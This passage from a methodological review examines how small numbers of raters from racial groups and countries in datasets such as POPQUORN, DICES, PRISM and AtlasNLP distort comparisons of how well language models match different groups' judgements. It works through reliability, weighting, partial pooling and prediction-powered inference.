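Having few ratings per comment can also make a group appear to disagree with everyone else. The comments in POPQUORN's offensiveness task came from Ruddit, an earlier dataset that scores Reddit comments for offensiveness from −1 to 1. Pei and Jurgens averaged each racial group's ratings of each comment and compared the averages with the Ruddit scores. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. They inferred that Ruddit's annotators were more likely to have been White and that its scores might largely reflect White people's views.

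The White averages, however, rest on many more ratings. Random error weakens a correlation, and averaging over more ratings reduces random error. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings when a single rating has reliability r:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability here is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between items. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula on a dataset in which 13 people rated the similarity of 353 word pairs. Reliability was 0.59 for a single rating and 0.95 for the average of 13, as the formula predicts. They also collected two new sets of ratings and found that the formula, using only two ratings per pair, closely predicted the reliability of averages of up to 13 ratings.

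If a single POPQUORN rating has a reliability of 0.29 (the pool's Krippendorff's alpha) whatever the rater's race, and all three groups' underlying views are equally close to the Ruddit scores, then a group's correlation with Ruddit should be the White group's correlation multiplied by √(R_group / R_White).

| Raters | Ratings per comment, where there are any | Reliability of the average | Expected correlation | Observed correlation |
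|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6.4 | 0.72 | – | 0.66 |
| Black | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.49 | about 0.4 |
| Asian | 1.3 | 0.35 | 0.46 | about 0.4 |
| All raters | 8.7 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The smaller number of ratings would by itself lower the correlation from 0.66 to between 0.46 and 0.49, roughly 70% to 80% of the observed drop. The effect is probably slightly larger, because many comments have only one rating from a Black or Asian rater, and single ratings are especially noisy. Allowing for the uneven counts lowers both expected correlations to about 0.45. A correlation of 0.4 across about 1,000 comments has a margin of about ±0.05 from chance alone, so little of the drop is left to explain.

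Ruddit's annotators may still have been mostly White, but these correlations are weak evidence of it. The calculation assumes that the reliability of 0.29 applies within each group. If Black raters agreed with each other less than White raters did, their expected correlation would be even lower. If they agreed more, the evidence for a real difference would be stronger. A more direct test would be to keep only one or two White ratings per comment in the public data and recalculate the correlation.

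Alipour and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the groups' averages with ratings from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. The correlations were 0.67 for White raters, 0.42 for Black raters and 0.48 for Asian raters. Averages based on few ratings would lower the Black and Asian correlations here too, but the same pattern would appear if the model's ratings really were closer to White raters' views.

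### Distance scores with a sparse reference

Scores that compare whole distributions have a further problem. Suppose that, if every member of a group rated a comment on a five-point scale, 40% would choose 1, 30% 2, 20% 3 and 10% 4. One model predicts these shares exactly, and another puts all its probability on 2. The table gives each model's average score, calculated with the earlier earth mover's distance formula, for reference distributions based on different numbers of randomly chosen members.

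| Ratings in the reference | Model with the exact shares | Model that puts everything on 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Whole group | 1.00 | 0.80 |

When a group has only one rating per comment, the reference is a single point, and a model that correctly spreads its probability is always penalised for the part it places elsewhere. The perfect model scores 0.73, lower than the overconfident one. The perfect model would also appear to favour a group with six ratings per comment, scoring 0.89 for that group and 0.73 for a group with one, even if the two groups held identical views. Averaging over thousands of comments does not remove the penalty, because it applies to every comment.

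Occhipinti and colleagues tested for this distortion because many of their Black and Asian cells contained only one rating per item. They kept one random rating per group for each item, recalculated the scores, and averaged the results over 20 random draws. Among base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the gaps between groups shrank substantially and a few reversed. The gaps also shrank among instruction-tuned models, but all of these models still matched White raters best.

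The worked example suggests that the base models were more affected because they spread their probability widely, which a single-point reference penalizes more. On a measure of spread from 0 (all on one answer) to 1 (equal shares), base models averaged 0.92 and instruction-tuned models 0.27. Occhipinti and colleagues concluded that the order of the groups was meaningful for instruction-tuned models, but that the size of the gaps was partly a product of the data. Published gaps that lack such a check could mostly reflect the number of raters in each group.

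The problem affects classifier scores as well as distance scores. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) shows that a classifier's score against a panel of one, three or five raters can differ from its score against the true labels, by an amount that depends on how well the raters agree and how accurate the classifier is. In the public datasets it lists, agreement between raters ranges from 0.09 to 0.94 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on social judgements tends to be towards the lower end of such ranges, so small panels are least reliable for the questions that demographic comparisons usually address.

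### Combining attributes

Occhipinti and colleagues use two genders, eight age brackets, three racial groups and three levels of education, which combine into 144 possible profiles. Their offensiveness data has only 251 raters, an average of 1.7 per profile, and many profiles must be empty because raters are not evenly spread.

POPQUORN's offensiveness task had about 32 Black raters. If half were women, about 16 Black women took part, and 42% of the comments would have a rating from at least one of them. If these women were spread evenly over eight age brackets, each bracket would have two women, who together would have rated about 7% of the comments. Splitting each bracket by education would leave an average of less than one person per cell.

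A regression can avoid some of this by adding separate effects for race and gender, but it would then miss a pattern like the one in DICES-350. It would take about 836 people, 209 in each of the four race and gender groups, to test whether the gap between Black and White women differs by 0.2 points from the gap between Black and White men. Detecting a 0.2-point difference between two racial groups takes 210 people in total, about a quarter as many, because that test involves only one difference and its error instead of two.

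### Weighting

Survey researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by weighting each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, so members of under-represented groups count for more. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) applies this to annotator pools by copying ratings from under-represented groups until the pool matches the population. In its experiments, models trained on unrepresentative pools were worse at predicting offensive language. Copying improved their calibration (how well their probabilities matched actual frequencies) without any new ratings. The benefit was harder to assess for hate speech, which was rare in the data.

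In the recommended procedure, researchers first identify characteristics that affect both who becomes an annotator and how they rate. They then collect data on those characteristics from annotators, find matching population figures, calculate weights and use the weights in training. This could correct for imbalances in education or politics as well as race, but only if the dataset's makers asked annotators about them.

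For an empty group, the weight requires division by zero, and there is nobody to give it to. For a small group, the weight exists but is risky. Suppose that a group makes up 13% of the population and supplies three of the 300 raters in a pool. Each of the three gets a weight of 13, and everyone else gets a weight of 0.88. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

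Here it gives 122, so the weighted pool estimates a population average about as precisely as 122 unweighted people would. If one of the three raters is careless, that rater's errors count 13 times.

These weights do not improve demographic-conditioned evaluation. If all three members of a group have the same weight, it cancels out of the group's average, so neither the average nor its interval of ±1.28 points changes. Copying their ratings makes the standard error too small if a researcher counts the copies as new people. Weighting helps when estimating the average of a whole population, provided that every group has enough members.

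### Partial pooling

Another repair is to borrow information from other groups. In partial pooling, a researcher estimates a group's average by mixing its own observed average with the average of all groups:

estimate = B × (group's average) + (1 − B) × (overall average)

B = τ² / (τ² + V)

V is the variance of the group's average, from the formula near the start of this section, and τ is the standard deviation of the true differences between groups. The shrinkage factor, B, is close to 1 for a large group, whose estimate stays near its own average, and close to 0 for a tiny one.

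In a hypothetical example, τ is 0.2 points, roughly in line with the POPQUORN coefficients, and a group's raters average 0.6 points above everyone else.

| Raters in the group | Shrinkage factor B | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ±0.39 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | ±0.33 |
| 23 | 0.78 | 0.47 | ±0.19 |

For three raters, the interval narrows from ±1.28 to about ±0.32. Part of this improvement is sound, because a researcher can estimate the spread between raters from the whole pool. Treating that spread as known narrows the interval to ±0.58. The rest of the improvement comes from assuming that groups rarely differ by much. Under that assumption, the interval would be ±0.39 even with no raters from the group, so the three raters add very little information.

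That assumption is hard to check. A pool with four racial groups has only four averages from which to estimate τ, and a missing group may not resemble the groups that took part. If a group's norms are unusual, partial pooling will obscure the difference by moving the group's estimate towards the overall average, until enough of its members have rated the material. Until then, a model that matches the overall average would also look better for that group than it should.

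Partial pooling is still a sensible way to analyse several small groups together, because it discourages people from reading too much into the most extreme average. Homan and colleagues used multilevel models, the usual method for partial pooling, on 1,340 chatbot conversations with 60 to 104 raters each.

### Combining human and model ratings

Prediction-powered inference uses a language model to supplement scarce human ratings. The researcher collects model ratings for every item and human ratings for a few, then uses the few to correct the model's average:

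estimate = average model rating on all items + average of (human rating − model rating) on the items people rated

If the model rates everything half a point too high for a group, the second term removes that half point. Later versions multiply the model's ratings by a tuning factor, so that the estimate is just the average of the human ratings when the model is useless.

The possible gain depends on the correlation, c, between the model's ratings and individual human ratings. If model ratings are plentiful, the best tuning factor multiplies the variance by 1 − c². In POPQUORN, the text of a comment explains about 29% of the variation in offensiveness ratings, according to the analysis by Hu and Collier described earlier. A model that sees only the text therefore cannot reduce the variance by more than 29%, which would make an interval about 16% narrower. This is equivalent to having 141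 human ratings instead of 100, which is useful for a large group but helps little when a group has only three members.

Even that gain may not occur for a group with very few raters. The interval of ±1.28 for three raters is calculated as if the researcher already knew how offensive each comment is. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether those three people are typical of their group, and a language model has no information about that.

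*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) adapts the method to estimate a separate average for each demographic group. In the adaptive version, people first rate a random set of items. An algorithm then identifies the groups whose ratings the language model predicts worst and samples more human ratings from them. The estimate corrects for this uneven sampling.

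They took 1,000 ratings from each of POPQUORN's politeness and offensiveness tasks, used 200 as the human sample, and repeated this 20 times. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the 95% interval contained the target, so it should be about 95%. For three age groups' offensiveness ratings, coverage averaged 95% with both uniform and adaptive sampling. With GPT-5.2 alone, coverage ranged from 12% to 53%, depending on the prompt.

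Mehrotra and colleagues reported POPQUORN coverage by age, not race, but they counted the ratings used from each racial group. On politeness, adaptive sampling raised the average number of ratings by Black raters from 28.8 to 34.3. On offensiveness, it lowered the number from 9.0 to 6.8, although several other studies have found that models match Black raters poorly on that task. An algorithm's estimate of how badly a model predicts a group's ratings can easily be wrong when it is based on only a few of them.

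They tested coverage by ethnicity on a different dataset, in which people judged whether replies in conversations were sarcastic. They estimated the percentage of each group's ratings that marked a reply as sarcastic. The method again used 200 human ratings, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, supplied the rest.

| Group | Ratings in the data | Human ratings used, uniform sampling | Coverage, uniform | Coverage, adaptive | Average error, uniform | Average error, adaptive |
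|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 746 | 150 | 90% | 100% | 2.6 points | 3.1 points |
| Black | 117 | 23 | 95% | 100% | 8.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Asian | 70 | 14 | 85% | 95% | 8.8 points | 12.4 points |
| Mixed | 43 | 9 | 75% | 95% | 14.3 points | 14.3 points |

With uniform sampling, coverage was lowest for the two smallest groups. The Asian group had three misses in 20 repetitions, which could be chance. The mixed-ethnicity group had five, which would happen about once in 400 tries if the true coverage were 95%. The method's guarantee holds for large samples, not for samples as small as nine ratings.

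Adaptive sampling restored the coverage, but it did not make the estimates for the smallest groups more accurate. An average error of 14 percentage points implies an interval of roughly ±35 points if the errors follow a bell curve. Even with correct coverage, an interval that wide can be unusable. Adaptive sampling did slightly reduce the error for Black raters, whose judgements the model predicted worst, after collecting 38% more ratings from them.

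The approach also depends on the model's errors differing between groups. Mehrotra and colleagues ran 21 tests for such differences in three further datasets, including the sarcasm one, and none was significant after correction for multiple testing. They did not run the adaptive method on the other two datasets because they expected no advantage, and they recommend checking the first random set of ratings before choosing the adaptive method. They left combinations of attributes to future work, partly because sparse cells would make the model's errors hard to predict.

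Even perfect coverage here would show only that the intervals contained each group's average in the dataset. For people of mixed ethnicity, the test was whether about nine ratings could recover the average of 43, and the intervals don't account for how the people who gave those 43 ratings might differ from other people of mixed ethnicity. For a group with no raters, the correction term can't be calculated, which leaves only the language model's uncorrected estimate.

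## Racial groups in the main rating datasets

Reliably detecting a 0.2-point gap between two groups takes about 105 raters from each, by the earlier estimate. Of the datasets in the table below, only PRISM is listed with that many raters from any group other than White people, and its participants did not all rate the same material.

Earlier sections introduced POPQUORN and DICES-350. DICES-990 is the larger companion to DICES-350, and MINT contains ratings of how intimate tweets are. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents PRISM, for which people chatted with language models about subjects they chose and scored the replies from "Terrible" to "Perfect". *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) presents the Perturbation Augmentation NLP Dataset (PANDA), for which paid workers rewrote texts to refer to people of a different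 race, gender or age.

| Dataset | People recruited | Racial groups in the pool | Kept or used | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN (offensiveness) | 262 | White (about 192), Black (about 32), Asian (about 19), Hispanic (about 5), rarer answers | 246 in the regression | White, Black, Asian, Hispanic |
| DICES-350 | 123 | White 30, Black 29, Asian 26, Latine 22, multiracial 16 | 104 after quality checks | All five |
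| DICES-990 | 173 | Multiracial 66, Asian 53, White 27, Latine 16, Black 11 | 160 after quality checks | Designed to compare countries and genders |
| MINT (English tweets) | 261 | White (at least 85), Asian, Black, Hispanic, multiracial, Pacific Islander | 237 in a 2026 study | Asian, Black, White |
| PRISM | 1,500 | White 969, Black 122, Hispanic 122, Asian 95, mixed 68, Middle Eastern or Arab 14, Indigenous 8, other 17, not stated 86 | 1,396 held conversations | Indigenous and Middle Eastern people merged into "Other" |
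| PANDA | 524 | Skewed White | 163 chosen for harder texts | No systematic comparison by worker's race |

The POPQUORN counts are estimates. The first three come from each group's share of the ratings in the version that Alipour and colleagues used, and the Hispanic count is inferred from a standard error. The PRISM counts add up to 1,501, one more than the number of participants.

### Planned and actual groups in the DICES datasets

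For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues planned to recruit 120 people, with ten in each combination of four racial groups and three generations, or 30 per racial group. They recruited 123, but 16 were multiracial, a group not in the plan. The other 107 were 30 White, 29 Black, 26 Asian and 22 Latine raters.

The quality checks then removed five Asian, six Black, three multiracial and five White raters. That left 91 people in the planned cells, an average of 7.6 per cell instead of ten. Nearly half of all remaining raters belonged to Generation Z, so the cells for older people average fewer than seven.

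DICES-990 had no racial targets for its rater pool, which included 11 Black raters. Each rater saw only some of the conversations, so a conversation received between four and five ratings from Black raters on average, compared with 23 for every conversation in DICES-350.

The racial labels in DICES-990 are also hard to interpret. Of its 173 raters, 93 were in India, but only 53 in total are listed as Asian. At least 40 of the raters in India must appear under another label, most likely "multiracial", which has 66 people. If so, the multiracial raters in DICES-990 have little in common with the multiracial Americans in DICES-350, and merging the two datasets by race would combine different populations. The numbers of men and women in DICES-990 add up to 170 of the 173 raters, and the three generations add up to only 117.

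### Hispanic raters in POPQUORN

POPQUORN's offensiveness pool of 262 raters seems to have included about five Hispanic people. Hispanic people make up about a fifth of the US population, so a pool that matched the population would have included about 50. Prolific apparently had no Hispanic quota, which may explain the shortage. Some Hispanic raters may also have described themselves as White or Black in the survey.

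Pei and Jurgens included Hispanic raters in their regression but not in their comparison with the Ruddit scores. They excluded 16 people from the regression, not all of them from small racial groups, because they also removed rare answers about gender, age and education, such as one person's choice of "other" for education. The pool therefore had at most 16 people from all the racial groups missing from the regression combined, including Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

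### The DEMO collection

Combining datasets is one possible way to address the problem of small groups. *Beyond Demographics*, by Orlikowski and colleagues, uses a combined collection called DEMO, which contains ratings by 2,614 people in the United States from five sources: MINT, POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness tasks, DICES-350, and an older dataset of tweets rated for sentiment.

The sources asked about race in different ways, so the team converted the answers into eleven common categories: White, Black, Asian, multiracial, Hispanic or Latino, Native American, Pacific Islander, Arab, Middle Eastern, "Other" and "Unknown". The appendix lists these categories but doesn't show which original answers went into each. "Arab" and "Middle Eastern" are separate, which suggests that the team carried over some labels unchanged from different forms.

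Despite the long list, most of the pools are heavily White. The appendix gives the ten most common demographic profiles in each task, where a profile combines gender, age, race and education.

| Task | Raters | People in the ten most common profiles | White people among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy (MINT) | 261 | 85 | 85 |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | 262 | 78 | 78 |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | 506 | 164 | 164 |
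| Sentiment | 1,481 | 655 | 655 |
| Safety (DICES-350) | 104 | 45 | 15 |

In four of the five tasks, the ten most common profiles are all White. DICES-350 is the exception because its makers set targets for each racial group.

Combining the datasets gives a total of 2,614 people, which increases the number in a racial group but not the number who rated any particular comment. The sentiment task supplied 57% of the people and was open only to those over 50. An analysis of all Black raters in DEMO would therefore mix older people who rated the sentiment of tweets with younger people who rated the safety of chatbots, and the two groups never rated the same text.

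Some of DEMO's figures also conflict. Orlikowski and colleagues report 104 raters and 36,050 ratings for the safety task, but 104 people who each rated 350 conversations would produce 36,400 ratings. The published total matches 103 people. Their training, validation and test sets contain 123 raters and 43,050 ratings, which is all of DICES-350 before quality checks. Their models may therefore have learned partly from the 19 people whose work Aroyo and colleagues rejected. In the text, they also attribute the offensiveness ratings to 1,500 annotators, but that is the number of comments, and their table correctly lists 262 annotators.

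### From eleven categories to three

Occhipinti and colleagues started from DEMO and ended with three racial groups. They first dropped two of the five tasks for reasons unrelated to race. The safety task used a three-way scale and recorded generations instead of age brackets, and the sentiment task had only older raters. However, the safety task was the one whose makers had deliberately recruited Latine people, who made up 21% of its raters. The sentiment task had at least one Native American rater, a woman in her sixties with no education beyond high school, who is the only Native American among the example profiles in the DEMO appendix.

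The three remaining tasks had 1,029 raters. Occhipinti and colleagues removed those in several small categories: non-binary people, Hispanic or Latino people, those who had not finished high school, and the two oldest age brackets. This cut 58 raters across the three tasks. If it removed every Hispanic or Latino rater, they numbered at most 58, or less than 6% of the pool.

Removing the small group of Hispanic raters is reasonable when the alternative is to publish a score based on a handful of people. But a study of how well models match racial groups then has no result for the largest minority in the United States. A separate row with a wide interval, or a note giving the number of Hispanic raters in each task, would have shown readers how little data there was.

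Other racial groups are missing from the final categories with less explanation. The intimacy data includes at least two multiracial men and one Pacific Islander man, but the final categories are Asian, Black and White. The filter's description lists Hispanic or Latino as the only racial category removed.

The number of people left after filtering also differs from the number in the racial comparison. Occhipinti and colleagues report 251 raters for offensiveness. Pei and Jurgens had only 246 in a regression that still included Hispanic and non-binary people, so the 251 must include some people whose answers were too rare for that regression. These people may have counted towards the results for gender or age without belonging to any of the three racial groups. The table of ratings also gives a total of 43,402 judgements, although its three tasks add up to 47,740.

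### Proportional or equal-sized groups

POPQUORN used a proportional pool, meant to match the population's racial makeup, while DICES-350 used a balanced pool, which aims for equal numbers from each group. The table compares the 104 raters kept in DICES-350 with a hypothetical proportional pool of the same size, assuming the US population is 60% White, 19% Hispanic, 12% Black, 6% Asian and 3% multiracial. The intervals are for a group's average rating on a five-point scale. They assume 50 items per rater and use the same assumptions as before about how much raters vary.

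| Group | Raters, balanced | 95% interval | Raters, proportional | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | ±0.21 | 62 | ±0.13 |
| Hispanic or Latine | 22 | ±0.23 | 20 | ±0.24 |
| Black | 23 | ±0.22 | 13 | ±0.31 |
| Asian | 21 | ±0.24 | 6 | ±0.54 |
| Multiracial | 13 | ±0.31 | 3 | ±1.28 |
| Whole population | 104 | ±0.13 | 104 | ±0.10 |

The balanced pool includes many more Asian and multiracial raters than a truly proportional pool would, and somewhat more Black raters. It includes almost the same number of Hispanic raters, because a proportional pool would already have about 20.

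The balanced DICES-350 pool must be weighted to represent the whole US population, because only a quarter of its raters are White. After weighting, its 104 raters are about as informative as 59 people recruited in proportion to the population. Users who take the majority vote of all its raters as the American view skip this step.

Balancing also reduces the number of people needed to compare small groups. If Asian raters joined at the same rate as in POPQUORN, a proportional pool would need about 1,450 people to include 105 of them, while a balanced pool with 105 people in each of four groups would need 420. POPQUORN paid $12 an hour and the median rater took 13 minutes, so the ratings would cost about $3,800 for the proportional pool and $1,100 for the balanced one, before platform fees.

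Recruiting enough raters from each group is the harder part of balancing a pool. Aroyo and colleagues needed only 30 Latine raters but fell eight short. They also simplified their demographic categories, partly to make recruitment easier.

DICES-350 took many hours to rate, mainly because everyone rated every conversation. The median time for one conversation was two minutes, so rating all 350 took roughly 12 hours per person, or about 1,400 hours for the whole pool. POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings took about 57 hours. A balanced pool in which each person rated 50 conversations would keep most of the precision for group averages in a seventh of the rating time, but each conversation would have far fewer ratings from each group.

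For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues bought census-matched samples of at least 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States. These samples still differed somewhat from the census, and the researchers partly corrected for the differences. In other countries, they balanced participants by gender where they could and spread recruitment across world regions, but set no racial quotas. PRISM's size and international reach are therefore the main reasons it has more Black and Hispanic participants than the other datasets. Its 122 Black participants come from several countries, so their average rating would be a poor substitute for the views of Black Americans.

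None of these designs covers the smallest groups well. A proportional pool of a few hundred Americans contains a few Native Americans at most and may contain no Pacific Islanders. A balanced pool includes only the groups its makers chose in advance, and DICES-350 had no target for Native American, Pacific Islander or Middle Eastern raters. To study one of these groups, a dataset maker has to recruit it separately.

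### Indigenous raters in general-purpose pools

PRISM has eight participants classed as Indigenous or First Peoples, which is 0.5% of its total and the largest confirmed count in any of the six datasets. The count comes from the opening survey, which all 1,500 participants completed, but 104 of them never rated a model. If all eight rated models and each gave an average number of scores, they supplied about 390 of the 68,371 scores.

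The eight participants' scores could not provide a reference distribution, because each participant chose what to talk about and scored replies to their own messages. If one asked about abortion and another about a recipe, their scores would differ for reasons unrelated to their norms. This would be a problem even if all eight belonged to the same people, which is unlikely in a sample that covers several continents.

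For their analysis, Kirk and colleagues merged the eight with the Middle Eastern and Arab participants and those already listed as "other", forming a group of 39. They wanted larger groups for statistical power, but acknowledged that a category this mixed has little real-world meaning. The released data keeps each participant's own description, so other researchers can separate the groups again.

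Kirk and colleagues also compare PRISM with five earlier studies in which people gave feedback on language models. Some of the percentages that look encouraging represent only a small number of people.

| Study | People who gave demographic information | Native American share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 21 | 9.6% | 2 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 115 | 2.6% | 3 |
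| Bai and colleagues | 28 | 0% | 0 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 19 | 0% | 0 |
| Glaese and colleagues | 533 | 0% | 0 to 2 |

The largest share represents two people. The last row is uncertain because that study rounded its percentages to whole numbers, which could hide one or two people, although all of its participants lived in the United Kingdom. Across the five studies, about five of the 716 people who gave information about themselves were Native American. Another 209 participants in the study by Ganguli and colleagues gave no such information, so the true number in that study could be higher.

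### Groups in the text and groups in the pool

A dataset can contain many texts about a group without having many annotators from it. PANDA was designed to balance the racial groups mentioned in its rewritten texts, using six US census categories that include Native Americans and Pacific Islanders. About 14,500 of the 98,583 rewrites changed a person's race or ethnicity. If these were spread evenly, each group would have about 2,400.

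The people who wrote the texts were less varied. Qian and colleagues say their workers roughly matched those in a survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The survey found that the marketplace's workforce skewed White. Non-Native workers probably wrote most of the texts about Native American characters.

The workers had to make social judgements about which words indicate someone's race. One instruction was to change the name "Malcolm" so that it referred to an African American. Some workers replaced the name, while others left it alone because Malcolm could already be Black. Qian and colleagues accepted both answers but warned that workers' assumptions about names could have affected the data.

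They also worried that people might be worse at rewriting texts about groups other than their own. They noticed few such problems but did not test for them systematically. Four experts checked 300 examples and judged their quality fairly high. Such a check can catch bad grammar or a missed pronoun, but it is weaker evidence that a text about a Native American family would seem natural to Native American readers.

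In PANDA, the label "Native American" describes the characters in the text, not the people who judged whether the text was right. A user who sees thousands of examples with this label could overestimate how well the dataset covers the group.

### What broad categories hide

Even a group with enough raters may be too broad to have one set of norms. "Asian" covers people with family origins in China, India, the Philippines and dozens of other countries. When Homan and colleagues separated East Asian from South Asian raters in the DICES data, they found that women in the two groups differed from White raters in opposite directions. Averaging the two groups would partly cancel these differences and make Asian women look more typical than either group was.

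DICES-350 kept only 21 Asian raters, so an even split into East and South Asian groups would leave about ten in each. By the earlier calculation, ten raters would give an interval of about ±0.37 points. A dataset maker who wants to report on the two groups separately has to recruit them as separate groups from the start.

"Multiracial" is an even broader category. It includes both a person with Black and White parents and a person with Asian and Latina parents, although their experiences may have little in common. Someone who is Native American and White may be counted only as multiracial, which lowers the Native American total. This matters most for groups that are already small. If dataset makers let people select more than one race and release every answer, researchers can count that person in both groups.

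Qian and colleagues say one limitation of their categories is that the census classes Arab people as White. In a pool that follows the census, Arab people's ratings count toward the White average, so researchers cannot compare the two groups.

PRISM asked its 1,500 participants to describe their ethnicity in their own words, and they gave 264 different answers. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to sort the answers into groups. Some of its classifications were poor, such as classing a person who had written "american" as White. Two of the researchers then checked every distinct answer, together with any ethnicity the person had given Prolific. They disagreed on 20 of 343 combinations and settled those by discussion.

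Ambiguous answers were recorded as "prefer not to say" if Prolific had no further information. That category has 86 people, more than ten times as many as the Indigenous one, so a few unclear answers could change the Indigenous count substantially. Free text takes more work than a checkbox and still produces uncertain totals, but it preserves distinctions that a checkbox would erase.

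## Countries and regions covered by rating datasets

Most of the raters counted so far live in the United States. Datasets from other countries exist, but it is hard to tell which countries have them because dataset makers usually record the language of their data and often omit the country. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) tried to supply the missing country information for natural language processing, the field of computing that deals with human language.

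### How AtlasNLP counts datasets

Nwatu and colleagues started with 119,963 records from 1952 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers. They used a small language model to pick out 20,277 papers whose abstracts seemed to introduce a dataset, then used GPT-4o mini to extract each dataset's task, language and countries from the full text. People checked 400 of the results and found that the pipeline had repeatedly counted papers that only reused an existing dataset and inferred countries from the authors' universities, the language or a passing mention. The team tightened the rules and ran a newer model over the whole collection, which left 13,462 dataset records.

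A record can list represented countries, whose people or content the dataset covers, and producer countries, where the dataset's makers work. The team identified producer countries from the authors' institutional addresses. It classed a represented country as explicit only if the paper directly connected the data, the participants or the collection to that country, and as inferred if the evidence was weaker, such as a regional dialect.

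The team checked the records against AtlasNLP-Gold, its own hand-compiled list of 1,480 entries. Among the 225 shared records, Gold supported 94.7% of the explicit countries the pipeline had assigned. The revised rules had also removed 177 of the 187 wrong attributions found in the first check. In a separate test of 100 records, 96.9% of the producer countries were correct. The countries listed in AtlasNLP are therefore usually correct, but some may be missing, because the team left out countries when the evidence was doubtful and did not measure how many dataset papers the first filter had missed.

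| | Explicit evidence only | Including inferred countries |
|---|---|---|
| Records with a represented country | 2,447 (18.2%) | 3,506 (26.0%) |
| Countries with at least one record | 158 of 197 | 168 of 197 |
| Country-task pairs with no record | 79.2% | 75.0% |

On explicit evidence, 39 countries have no records. Five countries (the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany) account for 36.4% of the links between records and countries.

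The figure of 79.2% empty pairs overstates how unevenly datasets are spread across countries and tasks. The 197 countries and 30 tasks, such as translation and question answering, form 5,910 pairs, but there are only 4,421 links between records and countries. If each record has one task, distributing those links at random would still leave about 47% of the pairs empty. The rest are empty because datasets are concentrated in a few countries and tasks.

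### Documented datasets and actual annotators

AtlasNLP measures how often papers document a country, which differs from how many annotators live there. One record may involve thousands of raters and another none. A collection of online tenant reviews counts towards the United States because of what the reviews are about, regardless of where the annotators live. The counts also mix datasets of social judgements with datasets for tasks such as translation, where raters' norms matter less.

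A country can also have no records in the automated collection because its datasets were published outside the Anthology. AtlasNLP-Gold covers code repositories, dataset platforms and regional archives as well as the Anthology, and includes explicit datasets for 192 of the 197 countries. At least 34 of the 39 countries with no records in the automated collection therefore have a dataset. The automated collection also leaves out DICES and PRISM, which were published at a machine learning conference outside the Anthology.

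The country where a dataset was produced is a poor guide to where its annotators are from, since a team can recruit raters abroad, but it does show who decides what to collect. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough data to compare, foreign institutions alone made most of the datasets about the country. Only about 8 of the 37 datasets on Nigeria and 6 of the 55 on Egypt had a producer based in the country, compared with 75% of those on China. Multi-country datasets exaggerate this pattern, because a dataset that covers 21 countries and comes from one of them counts as foreign-made for the other 20. A Nigerian researcher at an American university also counts as an American producer.

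### Language as a stand-in for country

Few countries are documented, and language is a poor substitute for country data when many countries share a language. In AtlasNLP, France, Switzerland and Canada account for about 63% of the country links for French, although millions of French speakers live in Africa. The United States, the United Kingdom and India account for about half of the links for English. Language is a tolerable substitute in the case of Chinese, for which 89.2% of the links are to China.

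These percentages cover only records with an explicit country. English appears in 70.7% of records without a country and 49.9% of records with one, so the country is most often missing where the language gives little indication of it. Nwatu and colleagues chose not to infer a country from English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic or Swahili alone. A user who sees "Spanish" on a dataset of offensive comments cannot tell whether the raters were from Madrid, Lima or Los Angeles, and a word that is harmless in one of those places may be an insult in another.

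### Many countries, few people in PRISM

PRISM, the collection of conversations with language models described earlier, had 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries and living in 38. Those totals apparently count "prefer not to say" as a country, since the published table names only 74 birthplaces and 37 places of residence. Twenty-three of the birthplaces, including Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia, had one participant each, and another 23 had between two and nine.

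The recruitment platform, Prolific, caused much of this imbalance. Kirk and colleagues wanted fluent English speakers who lived in the country of their birth, and 69% of the eligible people on Prolific were in the United States or the United Kingdom. All 6,584 eligible people in Africa were in South Africa, and only 32 eligible people were in Asia, excluding the Middle East. The team ran separate studies for different countries and limited how many people each could contribute, but could not recruit people who were not on the platform.

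As a result, one or two countries dominate several of the regions in PRISM.

| Region of birth | Participants | Largest countries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 118 | South Africa 91, Nigeria 19 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 146 | Mexico 69, Chile 63 |
| Middle East | 50 | Israel 47 |
| Asia | 60 | India, Japan and South Korea 9 each |

A result for "Africa" in PRISM is therefore mostly a result for South Africa. For example, mistral-7b, a small open-weight model, ranked seven places higher among African participants than it did overall. Kirk and colleagues also found that rankings from samples of 100 people were noisy, so it is uncertain how large the difference really is and whether it applies to the rest of the continent.

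In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) invited the participants back two years later to compare personalised and ordinary language models, and 530 took part. The number of participants fell by 65%, but the number of named birthplaces fell by only 31%, to 51, because a country stays on the list as long as one person born there returns. Twenty of those countries had only one participant. The number of participants born in Nigeria fell from 19 to one, and all 14 from the Middle East were born in Israel.

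A better summary than the number of countries is how likely two randomly chosen participants are to share one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the countries' shares of the pool, then

effective number of countries = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

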